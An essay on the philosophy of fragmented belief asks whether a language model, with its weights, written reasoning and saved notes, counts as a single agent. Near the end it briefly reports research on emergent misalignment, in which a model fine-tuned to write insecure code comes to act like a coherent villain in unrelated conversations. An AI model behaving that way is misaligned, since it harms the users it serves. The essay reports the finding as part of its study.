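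David Lewis gave a more ordinary example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan adds that such a person might think north is at right angles to Nassau Street when he walks along it, but along the track when he is on the train.

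Lewis concluded that he had two consistent maps rather than a single inconsistent one. On one, the street and the railway both run east–west, and on the other they both run north–south. A single inconsistent map should have left him confused everywhere, but he found his way sensibly in both places. Egan adds that a full description must include when he uses each map, because someone could have the same two maps and use each where Lewis uses the other.

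### Reasoning as joining two belief states

Robert Stalnaker used the same idea in *Inquiry* (1984) to explain why people need to reason. In a passage quoted in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, he writes that a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each evident in different situations. Deduction can then consist of combining the two.

Egan's example is a friend who was watching a film when a thunderstorm cut off the power to the house. The friend went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same power, and was embarrassed when it didn't start. Suppose the belief state B₁ includes the fact that the house has no power, and B₂ includes the fact that the computer needs it. Neither implies that the computer won't start. But it won't start in any of the worlds that are in both sets:

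B₁ ∩ B₂

This is an integration failure in a person. Lewis's case is different because no possible world fits both of his maps. If he combines them, he learns nothing new about Princeton, only that he must give up one of his beliefs.

Christopher Cherniak explained why people don't compare all their beliefs. According to Elga and Rayo, he argued in 1983 that creatures with memories like ours constantly have to find what is relevant to their situation quickly, so they need a small short-term store that they can search fast, and they leave most of their memory unsearched. Lewis's contradiction involves three beliefs, no two of which conflict, and someone with 10,000 beliefs would have about 167 billion groups of three to check. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak concluded that a rational agent has to make some of the inferences open to it, but not all.

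### Information for one task and not another

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose that a description of what information people have should always include the tasks they can use it for. As an example, they ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers have to think about this, although they know "dreamt" and can spell it. These readers would have said yes at once if asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt".

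This resembles the reversal failure, because readers can go from the word to its last letters, but the puzzle gives them the letters and asks for the word. It also resembles the multiple-choice tests, where naming the answer makes the question easy. The match is imperfect, since people can often find "dreamt" by searching for a while, and nobody learned its spelling as a fact about the ending "mt".

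A closer example of theirs is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. But if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. Jack is invented, so he isn't evidence about how often this happens, but most people will recognise the experience.

Elga and Rayo describe such a person with an access table, which pairs each kind of situation with the information available in it. Jack's table has one row for when he gets a name and needs an apartment, and another for when he gets an apartment and needs a name. Only the first contains the fact about Beatrice. In the full theory, each row contains a set of probabilities. A person in condition c should choose the action a with the highest expected value according to the probabilities in that row:

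Σ P_c(w) × V(a, w)

The sum runs over the possible worlds w, and V is how much the person would value the result. If Jack had only one row, this would be ordinary decision theory. With several rows, each of his actions can be rational given the information available at the time, even if they aren't all based on a single view of the world.

Elga and Rayo don't think one row of a table is enough for belief. As a rough guide, they say that someone believes a claim if their table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with believing it. So there may be no sharp answer to whether Jack believes that Beatrice lives in 23-H.

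### Are the fragments real?

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that "fragment" doesn't name anything psychologically real. Psychologists have found separate memory systems, for example one for animals and one for tools, but what people recall depends on cues, and the facts a cue brings to mind aren't grouped by system. A picture of an octopus can remind someone of facts about octopuses without reminding them of facts about spiders, which are in the same system.

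Norby also thinks the theory explains nothing. It predicts that people will act on a belief when its fragment is active. But a fragment being active just means that its beliefs are guiding behaviour, so the prediction is that people will act on a belief when they are acting on it. If we add the conditions under which people recall things, those conditions explain the behaviour by themselves, and we no longer need fragments.

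Elga and Rayo reply that an access table isn't a diagram of the mind, just as ordinary decision theory doesn't claim that people have numbers in their heads. The table explains behaviour if each row covers many cases. From Jack's first row we can predict that he can answer a question about Beatrice and deliver a letter addressed to her, and from his second that he can't greet her by name through the door of 23-H. A table with a separate row for every question would be the empty redescription that Norby objects to. Elga and Rayo ask for a balance between detail and simplicity but give no rule for finding it, so two people could reasonably draw up different tables for Jack.

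Norby also objects that people can go along with a claim without believing it. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but I talk as if it were, to keep the conversation moving. If a belief only has to guide behaviour in some circumstances, then I count as believing that the tooth is gold. Elga and Rayo can answer that I don't, because I would show too little of the behaviour that goes with believing it.

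In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) respond more directly to the objection that fragments aren't real. They claim that fragments are separate stores in the mind, and contrast this view with the idea that beliefs form a single web.

| | Web of belief | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| **Storage** | One store | Several stores, which the mind can open separately |
| **Updating** | Takes account of all beliefs | Usually changes one fragment at a time |
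| **Contradictions** | Any change makes the other beliefs adjust | The mind automatically removes them only within a fragment |
| **Copies** | None | The same belief may be in several fragments |
| **Hardest beliefs to change** | Those that would force the most other changes | Those with the most copies |

Their evidence includes experiments on conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In another room, the bell rings without food until the dog stops salivating. Back in the first room, the dog salivates at the bell again. People show the same effect, and in some experiments it survived as many as 160 trials without the reward. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that training in the second room changed only the fragment in use there and left the original one intact. They give the same explanation for why training that reduces people's implicit bias often wears off after a short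 delay.

These results show that memory depends heavily on context, but they don't show that it has separate stores. The dog might have one consistent memory, that the bell means food in the first room and not in the second. Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves see no important difference between two stores that can only be searched one at a time and a single store that can only be half searched, and they say they have no idea how to tell whether a failure of access comes from storage or search. So Norby may be right about separate stores, but people still have information they can use for some tasks and not others.

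### Mistakes with all the information in view

Fragmentation explains why someone might never put two facts together. In *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* (2004), Schwarz doubted that it could explain reasoning in general. A bad chess player knows the rules and can see where the pieces are. The rules and the position together settle which move is better, but the player chooses the worse one. According to the fragmentation account, the player must not have known the rules or the position when choosing. But Schwarz says he uses both when he plays, and still plays badly.

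A reader replied that a bad player can't look many moves ahead. That is surely true, but it is a limit on how much someone can work out, not a division between things they know. Small language models also failed to combine facts that were next to each other in the prompt.

Mathematics is even harder for the theory to explain. If every calculation joined two separate belief states, Schwarz says, a person would need almost as many belief states as mathematical beliefs. Joining them would also teach the person nothing, because a mathematical truth holds in every possible world and so already holds throughout B₁ and B₂. Stalnaker answered that people who do mathematics learn something about symbols, for instance that a particular numeral stands for the answer. Schwarz objects that a Martian might reason about numbers without knowing anything about symbols.

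Elga and Rayo try to do better by making what a person knows depend on which sentences they are attending to. They begin with a problem for the unified picture. Suppose a proof goes from A₁ to Aₙ in obvious steps, and a person never has less confidence in a sentence than in one that obviously entails it. If q is the person's confidence, then

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

If a single set of probabilities describes a person throughout a proof, the person must be at least as confident of its end as of its beginning, however long and difficult it is. To avoid this, Elga and Rayo use a different set of probabilities for each step the person attends to. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* reports an objection from Bjerring and Tang (2023), who apply the same argument within a single situation. If someone can see in that situation that A₁ entails A₂ and that A₂ entails A₃, the probabilities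 for it also make it certain that A₁ entails A₃, which the person may not have noticed.

The paper suggests that the limit is in how a mind processes its representations. One can design a machine that detects both short entailments but misses the long one, without giving it two separate sets of beliefs. A processing limit explains Schwarz's chess player better than fragmentation does. Fragmentation still seems the better description of Lewis, who acted on two incompatible views as well as missing a consequence.

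### How much coherence does belief need?

Donald Davidson argued that someone's beliefs can only be so incoherent. We find out what people believe by looking for a mostly sensible pattern in what they say and do. If a man claimed that Nassau Street was a street, but denied that it was in a town, that anyone could walk along it or that it led anywhere, we would doubt that he meant "street" by the word. If he denied enough such things, we could no longer say that he had any beliefs about streets.

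Davidson did not think this ruled out divided minds. His essay *Paradoxes of Irrationality* uses a partly divided mind to explain how people can act against their own better judgement. Lewis's case easily passes the test, because each of his maps is coherent and they agree about nearly everything, including that the street and the railway are parallel. Davidson's argument is more of a problem for the countless tiny belief states that Schwarz describes, because a belief in a compartment by itself would have none of the connections that make it the belief it is.

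Egan argues in *Seeing and believing* that even a person with unlimited time and memory would do better with some divisions between their beliefs, because people form some beliefs in unreliable ways. Suppose a driver sees a mirage and can't help believing that there is water on the road. If her beliefs were unified, she would infer that it had rained, that the forecast was wrong and that her garden didn't need watering. If the belief only affects her driving, she slows down unnecessarily but still waters the garden. More processing power would make a driver with unified beliefs worse off, since she would draw more false conclusions.

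The argument holds only if the driver can't stop herself from forming the false belief. If she could recognise the mirage and discount it, she wouldn't need the division. Egan also doesn't claim that every division helps. Someone driving around Baltimore doesn't need to think about the streets of New Brunswick, but would be in trouble if those were the only streets that came to mind.

### What makes a divided thinker one agent?

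There are at least five possible tests of whether someone with divided beliefs is one agent. Each person in the table fails one of them but still has much of what the others require.

| Test | Someone who fails it | What this person still has |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Lewis, with his two maps | He can compare the maps and wants to get Princeton right |
| **Drawing conclusions unprompted** | The friend in the power cut | Consistent beliefs, and the right conclusion once the computer fails to start |
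| **Using the same information for every action** | A patient who can put a card through a slot but can't turn the card to match the slot's angle | A wish to answer correctly, and no contrary belief about the angle |
| **Combining beliefs when a question calls for it** | The bad chess player | Consistent beliefs about the rules and the position, all in use |
| **Commitment to resolving conflicts** | Someone who notices a contradiction in their beliefs and doesn't care | The ability to resolve it |

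The first three tests are too strict, because ordinary people can fail them and we still regard each person as a single agent. Everyone misses obvious conclusions sometimes. The patient with the card has damaged vision, but healthy people also know things that they can use in only one way. Elga and Rayo point out that cyclists usually begin a right turn by steering left, and that most of them would say the opposite if asked.

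Consistency may not even be something that a single agent always needs. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, discusses Anna, a historian who believes every claim in her book and also believes that the book contains at least one mistake. These beliefs can't all be true. Lai takes this as a sign that her beliefs are fragmented, and argues that the demand for consistency doesn't apply to ordinary people, because it presupposes a unified mind. But Anna doesn't need to be fragmented. If the book makes 300 independent claims and she is 99 per cent sure of each, the chance that they are all true is

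0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So she should be about 95 per cent sure that at least one claim is wrong, even when she considers them all together. Consistency isn't enough for unity either, since two strangers might happen to agree about everything.

A more reasonable test is whether an agent combines its beliefs when a question calls for it. Lewis would pass if someone asked him to draw one map of Princeton. Stalnaker describes a simple machine that fails. One part registers whether a first number is odd or even, and another does the same for a second number. The machine can't respond to whether their sum is odd or even until someone adds a third part that connects the other two.

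How strict this test is depends on the help we allow. Jack can't name the person in 23-H, but he would recognise the name if someone suggested it. If he may use a notebook, he can combine more than he can in his head, which also matters for a language model that writes down its steps. But if he may ask someone else, the test no longer distinguishes one agent from two, because two separate people can also combine what they know by talking.

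Carol Rovane's *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) gives one account of the difference. It defines an agent as whatever is committed to considering all of its beliefs and aims together and resolving the conflicts among them. If Lewis discovers that his two maps conflict, he has made a mistake and has a reason to correct it, whereas two colleagues who discover that they disagree can leave the disagreement unresolved. Rovane accepts that, on this view, a group of people could be one agent and one human being could contain several.

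Christine Korsgaard puts more weight on action. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she argues that people have to settle their conflicts because each has only one body to act with. Lewis can't walk in two directions at once, so he has to choose one, and he treats the choice as his own rather than as the result of a struggle between two maps.

Elga and Rayo borrow an example from Eric Schwitzgebel about Juliet, who sincerely argues that people of all races are equally intelligent but whose unguarded judgements are consistently racist. She may be committed to resolving this conflict but unable to do it. If commitment alone made someone one agent, Juliet would count as one no matter how little her arguments affected what she did. It seems more plausible that being one agent also requires some ability to act on the commitment, though it is hard to say how much.

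Egan leaves open how fragmented a single agent can be, and imagines a body that one agent might control by day and another by night. Suppose the daytime thinker finds a note from the night before and disagrees with it. If she corrects it as her own mistake, Rovane's account gives us a reason to count one agent with a bad memory. The case for counting two is stronger if she treats the note as someone else's opinion, which she may answer or ignore.

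## Is a model that reasons in writing and retrieves facts one agent?

A model that reasons in writing and retrieves facts is one agent while it works on a single question, in much the same sense as a person with pen and paper. It can combine its separate facts when the question requires them. The case is weaker over longer periods, because two runs of the same model may reach different conclusions, and a conclusion is lost when its run ends unless the system saves it and later retrieves it.

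### Four candidates for the agent

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask in *Where is the Mind?* which of a language model's processes and outputs we should attribute to the same mind. A system that writes and retrieves has at least four candidates for that mind. The first is the weights, which every conversation shares. The second is a single forward pass. The third is one stretch of written reasoning, from the question to the answer, including everything the model reads and writes. The fourth is the whole system, which also includes search tools and a store of text that outlasts the conversation.

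The hardware is a worse candidate than any of these. A company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may work on several conversations at once.

Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers also rejects the idea that we talk to the model itself, the function that its weights and design define, when we talk to a chatbot. That function is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and produces very different behaviour in different contexts. Chalmers wants whatever we talk to to last through the conversation, form a single system, and have coherent beliefs and desires. He therefore favours something closer to the conversation, which he counts as the same individual even if the company switches models halfway through.

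Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, doubts that anything lasts even that long. A person's memories, beliefs and character carry over from one moment to the next, but Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one of a model's forward passes to another. He thinks this is too little to make a lasting individual.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more passes between them. As the network processes each token, it saves lists of numbers at every layer, and attention draws on those lists at later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the 101st token can draw on the previous 100 through

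8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate connections, where 8 is the number of attention heads they count in each layer. Each connection carries 128 numbers, which makes about 8 million in all.

This is a good reply to the charge that the passes have little to do with each other. But if the company deleted the saved numbers, the next pass could recompute them from the same text with the same weights and carry on as before. So Birch is right about what carries over but underestimates how much it determines. The reply also works only within one run of one model. When a system saves a note for a later conversation, it saves the words but not the 8 million numbers.

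### Does a model have beliefs at all?

We don't doubt that Jack has beliefs when he can't name his neighbour in 23-H, but we can't assume that a model has them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question into whether a model has internal states that represent the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act.

They think the evidence for representations is strong. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. A separate classifier could then read the state of all 64 squares from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive evidence of dispositions, so they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

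They also attribute the representations to the network's temporary activity rather than to its weights. If that's right, it is odd to credit the weights alone with a view of the world, because the activity exists only while the model is running.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four criteria for counting a model's internal state as a belief. The state should be true often enough to help explain the model's success (accuracy), fit with the model's other beliefs (coherence), take the same form whatever the subject (uniformity) and guide what the model writes (use). A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

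Coherence matters most for unity because it lets us understand a model as seeing the world in roughly one way. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model should have the same degree of belief in "the cup is to the right of the dog" as in "the dog is to the left of the cup". This is close to the reversal test, where Gemini 1.5 Flash fell short on comparisons it had learned in fine-tuning and did better when the comparisons were in its prompt. So our verdict on a model's coherence may depend on whether we test what is in its weights or what is in its context.

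A measurement can also make a model look less coherent than it is. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested classifiers that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model internally treats a sentence as true. On a set of common facts, their accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that the classifiers had picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences, so the model itself may have been coherent.

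### The five tests

If we grant models something like beliefs, we can put the four candidates through the same tests as Lewis, Jack and the others.

| Test | Weights | One forward pass | Written reasoning | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Fail, since runs can contradict each other | Hardly applies to a single token | Fairly good in strong models | The store may contradict the weights |
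| **Drawing conclusions unprompted** | Fail, since nothing changes between runs | For some well-practised facts | If the text calls up the facts | If something triggers a search |
| **Using the same information for every action** | Fail, since a fact may work in only one direction | Doesn't apply to one action | Facts on the page can serve any later step | If the system searches before each action |
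| **Combining beliefs when a question calls for it** | Can't, unless someone runs the model | Sometimes | Usually, if the model can recall each fact | Usually, if the search finds the text |
| **Commitment to resolving conflicts** | None | No chance to revise | Possible until the run ends | Possible if the system saves its corrections |

Ordinary people fail the first three tests, so a model's failures on them are only weak evidence against its being one agent. The fourth test is fairer, and it separates the candidates in the left half of the table from those in the right. A model that has learned whom Russ married and where Hay was born can connect the two facts by writing them down, whereas Stalnaker's odd-and-even machine had no connecting part.

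Models consistently do badly when they rely on their weights alone, and Josh Batson of Anthropic thinks we were wrong to expect otherwise. He compares a model to a book that calls pizza the best food on page 5 and pasta the best on page 17. In his view, asking what the book really thinks misunderstands what a book is. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* quotes the comparison from an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The comparison came from Anthropic's finding that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and a separate, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true.

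The comparison to a book suits a model's weights but suits a run much less well. Pointing out the contradiction between pages 5 and 17 doesn't change either page, and a conversation doesn't change the weights. During a run, however, a model that has written that pizza is best and then that pasta is best can, unlike a book, read both sentences, detect the conflict and choose between them.

Separate mechanisms don't have to produce conflicting answers either. Claude answers both banana questions correctly. Conflicts arise when something changes one record but not the other, as with a marriage that a model stores once in each direction.

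A single forward pass may also be more unified than its column suggests. *No Space Like J-Space*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises a paper in which Anthropic's researchers found a small set of internal representations that a model can put into words and reason with. When they replaced France with China in that set, the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed. Those answers therefore depended on one representation of the country, which fits poorly with the comparison to a book of unconnected pages. But the set holds at most a few dozen concepts, and the model can perform automatic tasks without using it. A pass may therefore have a unified representation of the few things it is processing, while most of what the model has learned plays no part.

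### Otto's notebook

In the last two columns, the page and the store count as parts of the agent, though one could object that the agent only uses them. Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* gives the best-known argument against that objection.

Clark and Chalmers give the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because his notebook plays the same role as her memory.

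Before discussing Otto, Clark and Chalmers make the more modest claim that someone who multiplies large numbers on paper, or rearranges Scrabble tiles to find a word, does part of the thinking outside the head. They argue that the person and the paper guide behaviour together, and that taking the paper away lowers performance just as removing part of the brain would.

Written reasoning passes that test, since the models couldn't combine the facts about the invented couples without it. The steps a model writes during a run are therefore part of its thinking in that run, just as the tiles are part of the player's thinking. They still differ from Otto's notebook, because he keeps his notes and a model usually loses its steps when the conversation ends.

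The store is closer to the notebook. Clark and Chalmers list the features that make Otto's notes count as beliefs:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

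They aren't sure that the last one is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

Whether a system has the first feature depends on its design. Some systems search their store before every reply. Others leave the search to the model, which may instead answer from its weights or output "I don't know." Clark and Chalmers say that if a person sometimes answers "I don't know" without checking their own files, the information in those files counts less clearly as something they believe.

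The second feature depends on the search. The museum's address is easy to find because the question mentions the museum, but Hay's nut allergy is hard to find from a request for a cake recipe. Otto would have the same trouble if he were baking for Hay, because nothing would prompt him to turn to the page about nuts, and Inga might forget the allergy too. This kind of failure therefore doesn't distinguish a store from a memory, although a system that needs the right search words may fail more often than Inga does. Clark and Chalmers allow for slow or narrow access, but they are reluctant to call information a belief when someone struggles to retrieve it and succeeds only some of the time.

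Models don't reliably have the third feature, since they often ignore retrieved text that conflicts with what they learned in training. For many stores, this caution is useful. Otto has good reason to trust notes he wrote himself, whereas a web search returns pages by strangers. Clark and Chalmers expect the internet to fail several of their conditions for most people. A file of notes that the system wrote in earlier conversations is a much better candidate, and it also has something like the fourth feature if we leave out the word "consciously".

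A model's written steps count as part of its thinking. Its own saved notes can count as standing beliefs if it regularly checks and accepts them. The rest of what it can search is more like a library.

Otto was clearly an agent before he bought his notebook, so the notebook only had to extend him. Without its page and store, a model is just weights and single passes, which do badly on the tests, so the parts would have to form an agent together where there was none before. Clark and Chalmers's argument about thinking may still apply, because it depends on how the coupled parts work together, not on which came first. Their argument about belief depends more on Otto already being an agent. They claim that the notes guide his actions as Inga's memory guides hers, and they take for granted that there is someone acting.

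### Sixteen answers from one belief

We can test whether a model's answers about one subject fit a single view of it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models this way, using profiles of patients who might have chronic kidney disease, transcripts of Werewolf (a game in which some players are secretly werewolves), and descriptions of social science experiments whose results the models had to predict.

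There were 500 cases of each kind. The researchers asked the model 16 questions about every case, each in a separate prompt so that the model never saw its other answers. Three questions were about how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease. The other 13 were about decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

If the model has a belief about the patient, a single number z, its degree of belief from 0 to 1, should predict all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

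log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

where p is the probability that the model says yes. They required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every patient, and only z differs between patients. They fitted these numbers on one set of cases. For new cases, they worked out z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

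The prediction worked well for the most capable models. When a model chose to screen one patient and not another, the prediction ranked the two correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It also accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Giving each case two numbers instead of one made no noticeable difference. For the best models, a single question about the probability provided over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

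The researchers also asked for the same decision in three different ways. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. It is worth accepting when

z × r > 1 − z, which means z > 1 / (r + 1)

When r is 2, the model should accept if it assigns the disease a probability above one-third. It should screen the patient at the same threshold if the prompt sets a minimum probability of 33.3 per cent or describes missing a case as twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.

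Less capable models switched from no to yes at different probabilities depending on the wording, and often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder think even the weaker models may have had one belief about each patient, but converted it into decisions on a different scale for each wording. They don't call the difference irrational, since someone who dislikes gambling might also want better odds before betting.

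This is good evidence that strong models can act on one view of a case, but the test conditions were about the most favourable possible. Every prompt contained the full details of the case and asked for reasoning before the answer. A model could get a perfect score and still be unable to say who is married to Hay. The test also covered only single decisions, not long tasks in which an early belief has to guide a later action.

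The 16 answers came from 16 separate runs, so their agreement may only show that the same weights, given the same file, tend to produce similar answers. Two competent doctors who read the same file will also often make the same decisions without sharing a mind.

### Branches from the same reasoning

Smolin and Wilder's next experiment helps with this problem. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about each of 30 cases five times, without telling them to state a probability. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five separate times and asked for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model for each kind of case.

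Answers about one patient can differ because the model had reasoned differently beforehand, or because it gave different answers after the same reasoning. If V₁ is the variation between pieces of reasoning and V₂ the variation among answers that follow the same one, the share due to the reasoning is

V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

This share would be 1 if each piece of reasoning led to its own firm answer, and 0 if the reasoning made no difference. The researchers usually found it to be around 0.5.

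They also asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. They could generally predict an answer better, sometimes much better, from other answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning about the same patient. But answers that followed different reasoning usually had some predictive value too. Runs of one model therefore tend to have similar beliefs, though each run's beliefs also depend partly on what it has written.

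This suggests that the written reasoning is the better candidate. Once a model has written during a run that a patient's age and blood pressure are worrying, those sentences influence the probability it gives, its decision about screening and its response to a bet. They do some of what a belief does in a person. The experiment doesn't show how far this depends on the model having written the sentences itself, because the researchers didn't give one model's reasoning to another. A persuasive page might shift any reader's estimate. Neither of the two models was among the strongest in the study, and a stronger one might reach the same view more often whichever way it reasoned.

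### After the run

Half the variation in those answers came from differences between runs that started from the same text, so asking the weights for their view of a patient may give no definite result. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right in 90 per cent of runs, and that mistakes in different runs are unrelated. The chance that two runs disagree is

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent

and the chance that ten runs all agree is only about 35 per cent. Real runs probably agree more often than this, since they share the same weights and so tend to go wrong on the same questions.

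People also change their minds, but their new opinion usually replaces the old one. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model begins each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of previous ones. If it then has to answer without writing out its reasoning, it again has two stored facts that it hasn't combined.

The same applies to actions, since a system books a train or deletes a file by writing a command. If the model writes the command without reasoning first, its choice draws only on what it can combine in one pass per token, however well it would have reasoned. People also act without thinking, but unlike a model with fixed weights, a person who has thought something through often acts differently the next time without having to think about it again.

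A store of saved notes can make up for some of this. Suppose a system works out on Monday that Hay can't eat the local bakery's cakes because the bakery puts almonds in everything. If it saves that conclusion under Hay's name and looks her up before ordering for her on Tuesday, Monday's reasoning guides the order. If it doesn't save the conclusion, or saves it but doesn't look it up, it may order her a cake from the bakery. In the first case, the system behaves like one agent with a notebook. In the second, it is hard to say whether the same agent has forgotten or a new one has started from scratch.

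Rovane's idea of commitment gives us a way to decide between these. If Tuesday's run finds a note that seems wrong, it may correct the note as a mistake in its own records and change any plans that depended on it. Or it may treat the note as one more document, to quote or ignore. The more reliably a system does the first, the better the case for counting its runs as stages of one agent. This depends on the system's design and training, so two products that use the same weights could deserve different answers.

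It's much harder to make this case for all the conversations a popular model is having at any one time. Korsgaard thinks a person has to settle conflicts because she has a single body, and these conversations share nothing like that. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and nothing forces them to agree. One copy can recommend the bakery to Hay's friends while another warns Hay against it. The copies are more like people who had the same education than like one undecided person. If several copies shared a calendar or bank account, that would bring back some of the pressure Korsgaard describes, since two copies can't both spend the same money.

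### Facts and goals

Rovane's agent considers its aims together, not just its beliefs. Nearly all the experiments on combining knowledge concern facts, such as who married whom and which drug targets which gene. Smolin and Wilder tested decisions, but for most of them the prompt supplied the aim by stating a threshold, the payoffs or the cost of each kind of mistake. Their results show that a strong model's beliefs can guide its choices toward a goal someone else has set.

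A system could combine every relevant fact and still not act on the result. For example, a user might tell it to make a cake that uses up the almonds. It looks up Hay, finds her almond allergy and writes that the cake would make her ill. It has now combined the facts, but whether it changes the recipe depends on how much it cares (if "cares" is the right word) about Hay's health compared with following the instruction, which a two-hop question doesn't measure.

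A model's goals may not be fragmented even if its knowledge of facts is. Beckmann and Butlin discuss emergent misalignment, in which researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and it starts behaving like a fairly coherent villain in unrelated conversations. This fine-tuning can change the model's character almost everywhere, whereas fine-tuning on "Russ is married to Hay" may not even teach it to say who Hay is married to. Beckmann and Butlin link the change in character to directions in the network's internal activity that organise whole personalities, and they take seriously the idea that the mind, if there is one, belongs to such a personality.

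A personality that appears in every conversation would give a model a kind of unity that its knowledge lacks, but it wouldn't ensure that the model uses what it knows when it acts. For example, a kind model that has learned of Hay's allergy but doesn't recall it could still serve her almond cake.
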